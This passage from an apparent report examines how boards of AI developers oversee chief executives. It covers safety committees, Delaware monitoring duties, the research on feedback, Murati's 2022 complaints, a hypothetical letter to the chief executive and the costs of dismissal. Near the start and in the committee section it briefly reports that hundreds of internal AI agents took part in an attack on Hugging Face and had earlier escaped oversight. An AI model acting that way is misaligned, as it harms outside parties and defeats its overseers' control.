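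Outside evaluators don't depend on the chief executive for promotion, and they can compare one developer with another. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published their investigation of the Hugging Face attack in August 2026. The public learned from it and from OpenAI's own technical report that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack.

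But evaluators can examine only what the company shows them. Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) asked OpenAI why it had given the two groups data from only a limited period, and whether it had refused any of their requests. Representative Casar's office noted that METR had listed "whether this was part of a broader pattern" as an open question. A board would need that answer more than almost anything else in the report, because a pattern of failures, unlike a single failure that may be bad luck, reflects on how the chief executive runs the company.

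A board committee should choose the evaluator, agree on the scope and receive the full report when management does. According to Korbak and colleagues, Altman publicly promised on 12 September to give independent evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. This access would let them look for problems before an incident as well as after one.

The board can hire its own law firm to investigate a specific and serious accusation. Lawyers can collect emails, interview witnesses separately and compare their accounts. WilmerHale, the firm that reviewed Altman's dismissal, had a broad enough brief to also examine issues it had identified itself. But the client sets the scope and decides what to publish, and a thorough investigation takes months. The lawyers also need to be independent of management, and a company's general counsel can't easily investigate a chief executive they work with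 every day.

Several imperfect channels can work well together if they fail for different reasons. If each of three channels has a 40% chance of missing a serious problem, and their failures are unrelated, all three will miss it only about 6% of the time. If all three depend on the same frightened team, the figure stays close to 40%. Directors should therefore trace each report to its source before treating it as confirmation of another, which OpenAI's board largely failed to do in 2023.

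### What Delaware courts require

Delaware law requires directors to try in good faith to make sure that information about legal compliance reaches them, but it lets them choose how. The rule comes from Chancellor William Allen's 1996 decision about Caremark, a health-care company that had paid about $250 million after pleading guilty to fraud over payments to doctors who referred patients to it. Allen thought the case against Caremark's directors was very weak.

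The Delaware Supreme Court adopted this standard in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006). Directors breach their duty of loyalty if they utterly fail to set up a reporting system, or if they set one up and then consciously ignore it, for instance by disregarding warnings. Because the breach is one of loyalty, the company's charter can't shield them from damages.

In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), a stockholder alleged that the board of Blue Bell Creameries, a Texan ice-cream maker, had no system for hearing about food safety, the company's main risk. Blue Bell had sold products contaminated with listeria, and three people died in an outbreak in 2015. According to the complaint, the board had no food safety committee, no regular time for discussing the subject and no rule that managers had to report on it. Managers had received worrying inspection results, but the minutes contained no record of them telling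 the directors. Blue Bell pointed out that it had safety manuals and regular government inspections. The Delaware Supreme Court answered that these did not show that the board had tried to inform itself about a risk that was "mission critical" for a company that only makes ice cream. It allowed the case to continue, and the parties later settled for $60 million.

The Court of Chancery applied this reasoning to Boeing in 2021, after the two 737 MAX crashes. Stockholders alleged that no board committee was responsible for aircraft safety, that directors did not discuss it regularly and that employees' safety complaints had no route to the board. The court also let them argue that the directors had ignored the warning of the first crash by accepting management's assurances that the aircraft was safe and not investigating for themselves. Insurers paid the $237.5 million settlement.

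In a 2023 case about McDonald's, Vice Chancellor Travis Laster held that the duty also applies to officers, who must gather information and pass serious warnings upwards, though generally only about their own area of responsibility. Stockholders had accused David Fairhurst, the company's global head of human resources, of ignoring widespread sexual harassment and committing it himself. On Laster's reasoning, a head of safety who deliberately hides a skipped review from the board risks breaching their own legal duty, even if the chief executive wanted it kept quiet. Laster later dismissed the claims against McDonald's directors because they had responded to the warnings they received.

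Stockholders still find it very hard to win these cases. Allen called the claim "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law", and courts dismiss most of the cases early. Plaintiffs must show bad faith, which is much worse than carelessness, and must allege specific facts before they can question any witnesses. They usually find those facts in minutes and board papers, which the law lets them inspect. The Blue Bell and Boeing cases settled after courts ruled that they could go ahead, so no trial established whether the allegations were true. A board that has a safety committee, meets regularly and keeps minutes is fairly safe from liability, even if it supervises badly.

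Courts have also been reluctant to hold directors liable for failing to monitor business risks, as opposed to breaches of the law. This once left much of AI safety outside directors' duty to monitor. California's SB 53 narrows that gap, because a large developer that breaks its own published safety framework can face penalties of up to $1 million per violation. OpenAI's framework under the law mainly covers released models, but sometimes covers internal models that get around oversight. A board with no regular way of learning whether the company follows its framework would now look rather like Blue Bell's, though it is unclear whether a court would agree.

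### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI set up a board safety committee in May 2024. At first it made recommendations to the full board, and its leaders included directors Bret Taylor, Adam D'Angelo and Nicole Seligman (Carrier Management, 2024). Sam Altman, the chief executive, was also a member, so the committee was poorly placed to check what he told the board.

In September 2024 the company made it an independent committee. OpenAI's *Update on safety and security practices* names Zico Kolter, head of Carnegie Mellon University's machine learning department, as chair. The other members were D'Angelo; Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony; and Paul Nakasone, a retired general and former head of the US National Security Agency. Company leaders brief the committee on safety evaluations for major releases.

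Paul Christiano joined in September 2026. He had worked at OpenAI until 2021 and helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard method of training chatbots. He wrote that he hoped to provide expertise, and that his appointment was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices in particular. He said the world should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results".

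The committee's formal powers grew in October 2025. Under OpenAI's agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, it belongs to the nonprofit and has a contractual right to approve the for-profit company's actions on safety and security. It can require safeguards, including halting a release, and its chair can observe meetings of the for-profit company's board.

Kolter testified at the Musk trial on 12 May 2026 that the committee had twice "formally requested a delay of models". He said it had also asked for more information before its final review many other times, which had delayed the model too, and that nobody had pushed back. His first-hand, sworn testimony is evidence that the committee does more than listen to briefings. But the public doesn't know which models it delayed, for how long or why, so the committee may have caught dangerous mistakes or just needed a few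 more days to read the results.

The delays caused by the committee's questions may matter more than the two formal delays. If managers can't launch a model until the committee has its answers, withholding information delays the launch and costs them money. This reverses the incentive to withhold information in Adams and Ferreira's model, at least for questions the directors know to ask.

But it works best just before a release, and the Hugging Face attack happened during internal testing. The agreements also give the committee oversight of development, but OpenAI has not published the contract, so outsiders don't know whether the committee can stop a training run. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about the agents' earlier escapes. OpenAI has said the committee would oversee the investigation.

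In September 2026 OpenAI argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. If the committee had to approve those documents, managers would need its agreement much earlier.

### Time, expertise and independence

All the committee's members are part-time, and Not For Private Gain, a coalition that regards OpenAI's restructuring as a major loss for the public, found no public evidence that the nonprofit employs anyone to help them supervise the company. The coalition's argument relies heavily on what OpenAI hasn't published, and the committee may have unannounced staff. But OpenAI agreed to give the nonprofit the people and resources it reasonably needs, and it could answer the criticism by publishing the number of staff. Taylor, who chairs both boards, did little to reassure critics when he testified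 that the for-profit company "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization".

A committee member who gives two days a month has 24 days a year. If half of that time goes to eight major releases, each release gets a day and a half, and the other 12 days have to cover incidents, complaints and changes to the safety framework. A day and a half is long enough to question a summary, but not to examine the evidence behind it. A few full-time analysts reporting to the committee would probably help more than another director.

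Expertise is less of a concern. Kolter and Christiano are AI researchers, and Nakasone knows a great deal about computer security, so the committee is better equipped than most boards to challenge a technical briefing.

The directors' independence is harder to judge. In its September report, the coalition complained that every director except Kolter also sat on the for-profit company's board. Christiano's appointment partly addresses this complaint, but D'Angelo, Seligman and Nakasone still sit on both boards. D'Angelo also runs Quora, whose chatbot service Poe is a major OpenAI customer and might benefit from early releases. But he voted to dismiss Altman in 2023, so his business interests did not stop him from challenging the chief executive.

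Google DeepMind's AGI Safety Council, led by DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg, is a management body, so it can advise on risks but can't supervise the chief executive on a board's behalf. Anthropic's trust helps choose directors but doesn't review individual releases.

Older industries offer closer comparisons. The Federal Reserve requires a large bank's risk committee to have an independent chair and at least one member who has managed risk at a large, complex firm. Boeing's directors created an Aerospace Safety Committee in August 2019, a few months after the second 737 MAX crash. More than four years later, in 2024, a panel blew out of a Boeing plane. Investigators found that workers had removed the panel at the factory and refitted it without its bolts. Boeing had no record of the work, so even a diligent committee could not have learned of it from a report.

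## Giving feedback that a chief executive can act on

For a chief executive to act on feedback, directors have to specify the conduct at fault, the standard it missed, the change required and the date on which the board will check. The yearly review is the obvious time to give such feedback, but many boards waste the opportunity. According to *The CEO Evaluation Process* (2024), a guide from the American pay consultancy Pearl Meyer, directors are often reluctant to challenge a chief executive or nervous about the consequences of criticism.

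### The formal review, step by step

Saylor Academy reports that in Spencer Stuart's 2007 survey, 45% of directors said the compensation committee led the chief executive's review and 20% said the whole board did. At a developer with a safety mandate, the chair of the safety committee should also take part, because the chair has seen how the chief executive behaves when a release is running late.

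The chief executive starts by writing a self-assessment that goes through the scorecard and explains any missed targets. This is weak evidence of performance. Harris and Schaubroeck (1988) combined earlier studies of workplace ratings and found a correlation of only 0.35 between people's ratings of themselves and their supervisors' ratings of them, compared with 0.62 between peers' and supervisors' ratings. The self-assessment is useful for showing where the chief executive and the directors disagree. A chief executive who claims full marks for candour when three directors feel misled either doesn't know there is a problem or won't admit it. Directors who read the self-assessment before forming their own opinions will tend to argue with its claims and overlook what it leaves out. The committee can avoid this by collecting directors' feedback before sharing the self-assessment with them.

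Those answers come from a questionnaire based on the scorecard, and the main danger is averaging the scores. If five directors rate the chief executive's candour 5 out of 5 and two rate it 1, the average is a respectable 3.9. But the two low scores may come from the only directors who ever caught the chief executive in a false statement. The committee should ask for an example with every score and let directors answer that they haven't seen enough to judge.

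Since directors see little of a chief executive's conduct, the committee also interviews the people who report directly to him or her. This step is the most likely to hurt someone, because a chief executive with eight direct reports will easily guess who complained about a shortened safety test. An outside interviewer who passes on only what at least three people said gives them some protection, but this rule also suppresses any accusation that only one person could make. The committee should take such an accusation out of the review, ask the witness what the board may disclose, and investigate it separately.

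Promising confidentiality also limits what a board can say later. *OpenAI #12*, thezvi's commentary on Keach Hagey's reporting in The Wall Street Journal, says that OpenAI's directors felt unable to reveal how much of their information came from Mira Murati after they dismissed Altman, and that they kept largely quiet, mainly to protect her. The directors might have avoided this problem by agreeing with her beforehand on what they could make public.

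Interviews won't reveal much if people are frightened, as Korbak and colleagues say their former coworkers at OpenAI were after the dismissals of autumn 2026.

The directors then meet in executive session and agree on one message. They should settle the exact wording, keep it to two or three points and let only the people they have chosen deliver it. Otherwise, a sympathetic director may later tell the chief executive that the criticism was mostly one colleague's idea, and the chief executive will naturally prefer the mildest version. Directors may also agree only because the wording is vague. Nine of them can all sign a sentence like "communication could improve" because each means something different by it.

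The chair and one other director deliver the message in person. If the chair goes alone, the chief executive can blame the criticism on a personal quarrel, and nobody else can confirm what the chair said. Meeting the full board feels like a tribunal. At Anthropic, whose chair is also its president, an independent director would have to take the chair's place. The most common mistake is being too kind. The two directors spend ten minutes on praise, mention the problem in passing and leave convinced that they were clear. Reading the agreed wording aloud is awkward, but it prevents this.

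The chief executive should receive the same wording on paper and have a chance to add a reply. Without a written record, a board can't show that it ever raised the problem, which is usually worse than having an opponent get hold of the record in a lawsuit. Some directors would rather write nothing down because of that risk, and Murati's written criticism of Altman did come out at a trial more than three years after she wrote it.

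Before the meeting ends, the directors set a date on which one of them will check whether the conduct has changed. Otherwise they tend not to return to the criticism until the next annual review. Pearl Meyer advises boards to give feedback all year round, which is sensible, though there isn't much research evidence that frequency in itself helps. *Meta Analysis of Feedback Frequency and Appraisal Reactions* describes earlier studies that found anything from no association to a strong one between how often employees received feedback and how they felt about their appraisals. Those feelings don't show whether employees behaved differently afterwards.

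### What research on feedback shows

Feedback can make people perform worse. *The Effects of Feedback Interventions on Performance* (Kluger and DeNisi, 1996) combined 607 measurements of how feedback affected performance. These came from 131 controlled studies with 12,652 participants, according to CEBMa, a centre for evidence-based management. On average, feedback raised performance by 0.41 standard deviations, enough to move a typical person ahead of about 66% of those who received none. But in more than a third of cases it lowered performance. Neither sampling error nor whether the feedback was positive or negative explained these declines. Kluger and DeNisi later pointed out that this contradicts the common belief that feedback nearly always helps.

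Their explanation, which they called preliminary, is that feedback works best when it keeps people's attention on the task, and worst when it makes them think about themselves, such as whether they are good at the job or whether the boss respects them. Feedback that seriously threatened people's self-esteem had an average effect of 0.08, compared with 0.47 when there was little threat. Praise did almost as badly. Feedback that told people how they had changed since earlier attempts had an average effect of 0.55, compared with 0.28 for feedback that didn't.

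The most discouraging result for a board is that feedback had an average effect of 0.55 on simple tasks but only 0.03 on very complex ones. Running an AI company is very complex work, but a chief executive's job also includes some simple tasks, such as waiting for a signature before giving customers a new model.

The interviews in a chief executive's review are a form of multi-source feedback, in which managers hear from superiors, colleagues and subordinates. Kim and colleagues (2016) cite an estimate that 90% of Fortune 500 companies use it. Smither, London and Reilly (2005) combined 24 studies that followed managers over time and found that their ratings improved slightly after feedback, by about 0.15 standard deviations from superiors and subordinates and 0.05 from colleagues. An improvement of 0.15 would move a manager from the 50th percentile to about the 56th. Few of the studies had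 a control group, so some of these managers might have improved anyway.

Baldwin (2012) followed 5,128 people through four rounds of feedback over three years and found substantially smaller gains than that. Novices and people who began with poor ratings improved fastest. Some of their improvement may be statistical, because people with unusually low scores tend to score closer to average the next time, with or without feedback. Few chief executives are novices or had poor ratings when they got the job.

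What managers do with the feedback seems to matter more than receiving it. Walker and Smither (1999) tracked 252 managers for five years. Those who met their subordinates to discuss the results improved more than those who did not, and individual managers improved more in the years when they held such meetings. Smither, London and colleagues (2003) studied 1,361 senior managers, 404 of whom went through their feedback with an executive coach. A year later, the coached managers had improved by 0.17 standard deviations more than the others. The coaches were not assigned at random, so the managers who worked with them may have been keener to improve.

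Research on chief executives themselves is sparse and mostly indirect. In *Making the Same Mistake All Over Again*, Chen, Crossland and Luo (2015) studied the profit forecasts that companies publish. A wrong forecast is unusually clear feedback because the error is public and nobody can attribute it to office politics. Even so, companies with overconfident chief executives corrected their later forecasts less than others did. If these chief executives discount their own published errors, they will find it even easier to discount a director's remark about candour.

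In *Set Up for a Fall* (2011), Park, Westphal and Stern used surveys of American companies to show that chief executives who received more flattery and agreement from managers and directors thought more highly of their own judgement and were slower to change strategy when results were poor. In a 2013 survey described by Stanford Graduate School of Business, directors rarely named listening or handling conflict as strengths of their chief executive, and only two-thirds of chief executives considered their own evaluation meaningful.

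No one appears to have run a controlled trial of boards' feedback to chief executives. Feedback probably affects them in the same direction as it affects ordinary employees, but not by the same amount. A chief executive has more power to ignore criticism than a middle manager does, works on harder problems and gets feedback from people who see little of the work. But a board can change the chief executive's pay or end the job, which most people who fill in feedback forms can't. A general rating of leadership will probably change little. A specific request about a routine task is more likely to help, because such tasks are closer to those in the studies where feedback worked.

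### Mira Murati's complaints of September 2022

Written feedback to the chief executive of a leading AI company rarely becomes public. One exception is a document dated 30 September 2022, in which Murati listed complaints about Sam Altman's management and proposed some remedies. Field writes that Murati apparently shared it with Altman directly. The table sorts the complaints that Field quotes or describes.

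| Complaint | Does it name conduct? | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| "Constant panic" about projects, people and goals creates chaos | Barely; it describes a mood | None specific to it |
| Pressure to change priorities and move people between projects undermines focus | Yes, but Murati mostly writes "we" and doesn't say who did what | Raise proposed changes through official channels |
| She hears about Altman's concerns from other people | Yes, with the harm it does | Tell her directly |
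| Altman says an area or person is failing, and also that he may be wrong because he doesn't know what is going on | Yes | Go to her for information and hold in-depth reviews until satisfied |
| Altman and the executives disagree about how important the applied AI team is | No; this is a disagreement | None specific to it |
| Reaching $100 million in revenue matters more to Altman than how the company gets there | No; this is about strategy | None specific to it |

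The fourth complaint is the best feedback on the list. Murati describes something Altman often does, says when he should act differently (whenever he is unsure how things are going) and tells him exactly what to do. She doesn't set a date for checking whether he has done it, and "until satisfied" leaves the judgement to him. The remedy may have been good management, but Murati had an interest in it, because it would have made her Altman's main source of information about her own part of the company.

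The first complaint, that the chief executive causes panic, would have been much harder to act on. A chief executive who hears this may try to seem calmer, or may decide that the writer can't cope with pressure. If Murati had described one week in which her chief executive moved people between projects, and how much work was lost, he could have checked her account and changed the habit.

These passages contain no accusation that Altman lied. At the trial, Murati made the more serious criticism that he told different people opposite things (Bensinger and Babu, 2026). The closest complaint from 2022 is that he told her two things that seemed to conflict, which is milder because he said both to the same person. The document therefore shows that Altman had heard he was a confusing manager, but it is poor evidence that anyone had warned him about his honesty.

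According to thezvi's summary of Hagey's reporting, after Murati complained to Altman about his management, he brought the head of human resources to their one-to-one meetings until Murati said she would not share her feedback with the board. TBPN Digest's *Inside Sam Altman's firing* (2025) adds that this went on for weeks. Both accounts are second-hand, and neither connects the meetings to the document of September 2022. If Altman stopped because Murati promised to keep her views from the directors, it is hard to see this as anything but pressure, though there can be innocent reasons for inviting a head of human resources to a tense conversation.

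Murati has described the relationship more warmly. In March 2024, she told staff that she had "not been shy about sharing feedback with him directly", according to the newsletter Ben's Bites, which quoted her message from The New York Times. She also said that when the directors asked for her opinion of Altman, she told them what she had already told him, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI CTO Mira Murati says she was not involved in Sam Altman's firing* (2024). She still worked for Altman at the time, so she had reason to be polite. Two years later, after leaving OpenAI, she said under oath that she stood by her criticisms.

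If Murati did tell both sides the same things, Altman already knew much of what the directors heard from her in 2023. But he didn't know the most important part, that the people who could dismiss him took it so seriously, and a subordinate couldn't give him that information. Murati could ask Altman to lead more clearly, but she couldn't set the standard for his job or impose consequences if he fell short of it, and he was free to treat her requests as one colleague's preferences. He also had power over her career, so she had reason to leave out her most serious criticisms.

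Two months after Murati complained that she was hearing about Altman's concerns from other people, the directors learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. They could have sent him almost the same complaint, and as his board they had the authority to make him act on it.

### A letter to Northmere's chief executive

Suppose Northmere AI, the invented developer, has a new model whose required safety review is due to end on Friday 12 March. On Tuesday 9 March the chief executive gives 40 customers access, believing the review is complete because the last test has finished, although the final report is still outstanding. The next day the head of safety objects. The chief executive shuts off access within the hour and phones the chair of the board. The review ends on Friday and finds nothing serious.

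The directors discuss this in executive session the following week. A busy board might send this:

> Thank you for another outstanding year. The recent launch raised some concerns. In future we would like to see better judgement, a stronger commitment to safety and closer communication with the board.

A more useful letter, dated Thursday 18 March and signed by the chair and the head of the board's safety committee, would take a little longer to write:

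> On Tuesday 9 March you gave 40 customers access to our new model, three days before its required review ended on Friday 12 March. Your scorecard allows no access before a review is complete unless the board makes an exception, and you did not ask for one. You told us you thought the review was complete once the last test had finished. We believe you, and we should have defined "complete". The review found nothing serious, but we would be writing the same letter if it had. From today, a review is complete when the head of safety signs the final report. By Friday 2 April, please change the release system so that nobody can open customer access without that signature. If a model is released early anyway, shut off access at once, as you did this time, and tell every director within 24 hours. On Friday 16 April the head of our safety committee will watch an engineer try to open access without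 a signature. She will also compare review and access dates for our last ten releases, and we will meet you on Tuesday 20 April to discuss what she finds. The compensation committee will write to you separately about your bonus by 30 April. If we have a fact wrong, or if you can't meet the 2 April deadline, please tell us in writing by Thursday 25 March.

The chief executive might reasonably take "the recent launch raised some concerns" to be about the price or the publicity. The second letter gives two dates and a number, which anyone can compare with the release log. The directors also don't need to mention the head of safety's objection, because the facts come from the log and the chief executive's own phone call.

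Asking for "better judgement" and "a stronger commitment to safety" criticises the person. A chief executive who cares about safety will be insulted and start preparing a defence, which is how Kluger and DeNisi would expect feedback to fail. In the longer letter, the board compares one action with one rule and admits that the rule was unclear, so the chief executive has less to argue about. The clearer definition applies only from the date of the letter, since it would be unfair to judge the events of 9 March by it.

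The directors mention the clean result so that they can set it aside. If they had left it out, the chief executive might have concluded that the early access was acceptable because nothing went wrong.

The board can check this change by April because an engineer can test a lock in five minutes, whereas nobody could tell by then whether someone's commitment to safety had grown. The change also doesn't depend on the chief executive's memory or mood. Its weakness is that an impatient chief executive could press the head of safety to sign early. Northmere's scorecard already forbids dismissing the head of safety without the board's approval, and the safety committee should also ask them privately whether anyone has tried to rush them into signing.

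The first letter opens with praise for the whole year, so the chief executive could easily remember "outstanding" and forget the rest. In the second, the directors praise one specific action, shutting off access immediately, because they want it to happen again. They ask for one improvement, which is to tell every director and not only the chair.

The bonus is covered in a separate letter because people who are waiting to hear about money don't listen to much else. Since the breach was accidental and the chief executive reported it promptly, Northmere's rules limit any deduction to a quarter of the bonus.

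A letter of this kind is enough only if the chief executive made an honest mistake. If the release log showed that the head of safety had explained the rule on Monday, before the customers got access, the chief executive would have misled the directors. A lock and a clearer definition would prevent another early release but would not address the false explanation, so the directors would need to take firmer steps.

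## From warning to removal, and why surprise dismissals are judged failures

If a clear letter to the chief executive brings no change, the board still has several steps to take before dismissal. These steps give the chief executive a fair chance to improve and the directors time to prepare for a possible removal. OpenAI's directors discussed removing Sam Altman for more than a month in 2023 but used very little of that time for either purpose.

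### The steps of escalation

Escalation usually starts with a private warning. Directors tell the chief executive what to change, as in ordinary feedback, but add that the job is at risk. They find this very hard to say, so the two who deliver the warning should agree on the wording beforehand and ask the chief executive to repeat back what they understood. The other directors also need to have agreed to the warning, or the chief executive will start counting how many of them would vote against removal.

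Written terms follow within a few days, listing the conduct that has to stop, the deadline, how the directors will check and what they will do if nothing has changed. The deadline should suit the conduct. If the complaint is that directors hear about launches from the press, the board has to watch two or three launches, which may take six months. Terms that nobody could meet amount to a slow dismissal, and staff will see that if the letter leaks. The board also has to keep to the deadline, because the chief executive will take the next warning much less seriously if this one expires and nothing happens.

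If the directors can't safely wait, they can take away the chief executive's authority over the decisions that worry them. At an AI developer, these might include approving releases, changing the safety framework, dismissing safety staff or having any say in who joins the board. The chief executive keeps running everything else. Senior managers will notice the change within days, however. Many American employment contracts also let a chief executive resign for "good reason" and collect severance if the board materially reduces their duties, so someone should read the contract before the board acts.

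A board should open an independent inquiry when people dispute the facts, which may be at the start of the process. It can't sensibly set terms about honesty before it knows whether anyone lied. The lawyers conducting the inquiry should hear the chief executive's answer before they report.

Meanwhile the board gets a successor ready. It should already have chosen someone for emergencies, but now it has to ask whether that person would take the job in these circumstances and defend the removal to colleagues. OpenAI's directors apparently never asked Mira Murati whether she would defend Sam Altman's removal.

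Before removing a chief executive, the board prepares an explanation of what the executive did, which standard it broke, how the directors established the facts and who is now in charge. Witnesses approve any wording about them in advance. Many boards negotiate a resignation instead, which is quicker and usually avoids a lawsuit. However, the departing executive's lawyers often want both sides to promise not to criticise each other, which would prevent the board from explaining why the executive left.

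These steps are ordinary employment practice, though a chief executive is an unusual employee. There is little direct evidence about how well they work on chief executives, and a board will often need to take several at once.

The letter of 18 March to the chief executive of Northmere AI, the invented developer, set out the exact rule on early access but didn't threaten dismissal. Suppose that on Wednesday 9 June, five days before the head of safety signs the report, the chief executive gets an engineer to give a large customer access through a staff account, which the new lock doesn't cover. The head of safety finds out and tells the board. On Thursday an outside law firm copies the relevant messages. On Friday the chair and the head of the safety committee warn the chief executive in person that another breach would mean dismissal, and hand over written terms. Until the end of the year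 the safety committee will approve every release, and the chief executive may not discuss the episode with the engineer or the head of safety. The law firm will report by 9 July, and the chief operating officer privately agrees to take over if necessary. If the chief executive honestly believed that the rule didn't cover staff accounts, they stay on under these terms and lose up to a quarter of their bonus. If the messages show that they knew it did and told the engineer to keep quiet, they lose their job and the whole bonus, and the board publishes the dates.

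### What each kind of surprise costs

A dismissal can surprise the chief executive, the staff, or the investors and partners, and a board can often avoid surprising one of these groups but still surprise the others.

A board that dismisses its chief executive without warning mainly loses information, because the executive can't answer accusations they haven't heard, and some accusations have good answers. The executive also gets no chance to improve and has a real grievance to take to colleagues. The surprise alone rarely endangers a company, though.

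Surprising the staff is much more dangerous at a company whose main asset is people whom rivals would hire immediately. Employees who don't know why their chief executive has gone will listen to whoever talks first. The American law firm Foley & Lardner, in a critique written soon after the OpenAI dismissal, argued that the board had no clear communication plan, so Altman and his associates took control of the story on social media. Companies often announce bad news on a Friday so that fewer people notice it, but this Friday was a slow news day before a holiday week, which made things worse. The dismissal also derailed a planned sale in which employees could have sold some of their shares at a price that valued the company at $86 billion. Many of the staff therefore had a lot of money at stake, which the directors don't seem to have planned for.

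Investors and partners can withhold money or computing power, and they can offer the dismissed person somewhere else to work. Microsoft heard about Altman's dismissal minutes before the public did, and within three days it was offering jobs to OpenAI's staff. A private company can tell a major partner in confidence a day early, though the partner may then try to stop the dismissal. American securities rules forbid a listed company from giving selected investors important news before everyone else unless those investors agree to keep it secret. The company can still prepare to call investors and partners as soon as the announcement goes out.

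Every extra person who knows makes a leak more likely. If each has a 5% chance of talking, the chance of a leak is about 40% with ten people and 64% with twenty. Leaks can be very expensive. In November 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported that the board of Nvidia, the AI chipmaker, was preparing to dismiss its chief executive, Jensen Huang. Nvidia lost about $600 billion of market value before the directors had reached a decision, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Jensen Huang’s fate hangs on Nvidia’s board after overnight meeting*. A sensible board waits until shortly before the dismissal to tell anyone else, and then tells only the people it will need in the first few hours afterwards.

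### How often boards dismiss chief executives

Russell Reynolds Associates' *Global CEO Turnover Index*, which tracks large companies around the world, recorded 234 chief executive departures in 2025. O'Kelley and Combe, who work for the firm, counted 101 in the first half of 2026, down from 118 a year earlier and the lowest first-half total in nine years. Their figures, published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, also show that changes of chief executive in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, fell from 36 to 30.

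These totals combine retirements with dismissals, and boards seldom admit which is which, so researchers usually classify each departure themselves from press reports. They estimate that boards of large American companies dismiss roughly 2% to 3% of chief executives a year. If the lower rate still holds, boards dismiss about ten S&P 500 chief executives each year, or about one in six of those who leave.

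Departures over misconduct are rarer still but seem to be rising. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas counted 17 exits linked to allegations of professional misconduct in the first nine months of 2026, compared with five in all of 2025 and eight in 2024 (Ewen, 2026, *CEO exits due to misconduct have doubled compared to 2024*). With numbers this small, boards giving reasons more openly could account for part of the increase.

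Poor performance makes dismissal more likely, though boards often blame chief executives for poor results outside their control. In *CEO Turnover and Relative Performance Evaluation*, Jenter and Kanaan (2015) studied 3,365 departures between 1993 and 2009. They found that the chance of a forced departure doubled when a whole industry's performance fell from the top tenth to the bottom tenth. Jenter and Lewellen (2021) looked at all departures, whether or not they were officially labelled as forced, and estimated that 38% to 55% would not have happened if performance had been good, so a fair number of retirements are probably dismissals.

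### Why boards dismiss so few

In *Why Are CEOs Rarely Fired?*, Taylor (2010) examined whether boards dismiss too few chief executives. In his model, a board gradually learns its chief executive's ability from profits and other signs, such as market share. It then compares that person with a replacement of unknown ability and makes the change if the expected gain exceeds the cost. Real boards dismiss so few chief executives that the model fits the data only if boards act as if replacing one were very expensive. Taylor's own summary gives a minimum cost of $200 million, while Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, reports about $1.3 billion from the same research.

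By that second account, shareholders bear only about $300 million of the cost, in severance, search fees and disruption. The other $1 billion is what Taylor calls entrenchment, the personal cost to directors, such as the stress of the process or the loss of a friend. If a better chief executive would add $800 million to a company's value, shareholders would gain $500 million from the change. But a board that weighs the full $1.3 billion would keep the current chief executive. The model predicts that without entrenchment, boards would dismiss 13% of chief executives a year instead of 2%, and shareholder value would rise by 3%.

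Taylor calculates entrenchment as whatever is left after he has estimated the real costs, so his figure is too high if he underestimated the disruption. He also found that entrenchment was close to zero, even slightly negative, in the larger half of the S&P 500, perhaps because directors of famous companies worry more about their reputations. His model doesn't account for the possibility that a board that seems too friendly helped to attract a talented chief executive.

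Applying the $300 million figure to an AI developer run by its founder would be a mistake. The disruption from removing the founder could cost far more, which is a reason to keep them. But Taylor counts only value to shareholders. A board with a safety mandate also has to consider the harm a careless chief executive might do to everyone else, which is a reason to act sooner.

### Four technology companies without a successor

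The four departures in this table happened at well-known technology companies. In each, the chief executive left before the board had a permanent successor.

| Company and chief executive | Warning | Stated reason | Successor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hewlett-Packard, Mark Hurd, August 2010 | He knew for about five weeks that a contractor had accused him of sexual harassment and that the board was looking into it | No breach of the harassment policy, but breaches of conduct standards, including inaccurate expense reports | The finance chief stood in for about twelve weeks. Léo Apotheker then lasted less than a year |
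| Yahoo, Carol Bartz, September 2011 | Results had disappointed for a long time, but the chair dismissed her by phone | None in the announcement | The finance chief stood in for four months. Scott Thompson then left within five months, over a degree he didn't have |
| Uber, Travis Kalanick, June 2017 | Months of scandal, an outside inquiry, and a leave of absence | He said he was accepting investors' request to step aside | A committee of executives ran the company for about ten weeks until the board chose Dara Khosrowshahi |
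| Intel, Pat Gelsinger, December 2024 | The board reportedly told him to retire or be removed | Retirement | Two executives shared the job for over three months until Lip-Bu Tan's appointment |

Uber's board came closest to following the full escalation sequence. Lawyers led by Eric Holder, a former US attorney general, examined the company's culture, and the board accepted all their recommendations, including one to give some of Kalanick's duties to other people. He went on leave, and a week later he resigned under pressure from five large investors rather than the board. Nobody was ready to take over when he left.

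Most of the harm from having no successor ready came later. James Stewart of The New York Times reported in 2011 that most of HP's directors had voted for Apotheker without meeting him. A board that had spent the previous year getting to know three candidates would hardly have needed to do that. Ballinger and Marcel (2010) found that companies that used an interim chief executive performed worse and were more likely to fail in the long run, particularly if the interim was someone other than the chair. Part of the reason is probably that troubled companies are more likely to have no successor ready. But an interim chief executive also has little authority to make long-term decisions, which at an AI developer include whether to train the next model.

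None of the four boards took its chief executive back. HP's board kept to its decision even though the company's shares fell about 8% on the next trading day and Larry Ellison, the head of Oracle, publicly ridiculed it. Yahoo's board dismissed Bartz without notice or a public reason, and didn't reverse its decision either. So surprise alone doesn't undo a dismissal. Many removals also happen quietly and never become news, as Foley & Lardner point out, so people who judge surprise dismissals by the famous ones are looking mostly at those that went wrong.

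### Nvidia's reversal in November 2026

Nvidia's board took its chief executive back. On Sunday 8 November it announced an independent investigation, after reports that Huang had been, in Nvidia's words, "the target of a foreign intelligence effort". Two days later Nvidia said its independent directors had hired outside lawyers. On Thursday 12 November Nvidia announced that Huang had resigned with immediate effect. It thanked him and gave no reason. Colette Kress, the finance chief, became interim chief executive as the search for a permanent one began.

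The reason came five days later, on a call about the company's results. The new chair, Harvey Jones, said that Huang had resigned after the disclosure of personal behaviour "inconsistent with the company's code of conduct", according to Hanson, in *Nvidia Shuts Door on Jensen Huang Comeback*. Press reports had described several affairs, one of them with a woman whom US intelligence suspected of working for China. Jones refused to take questions about the resignation and said that the board did not intend to reinstate him.

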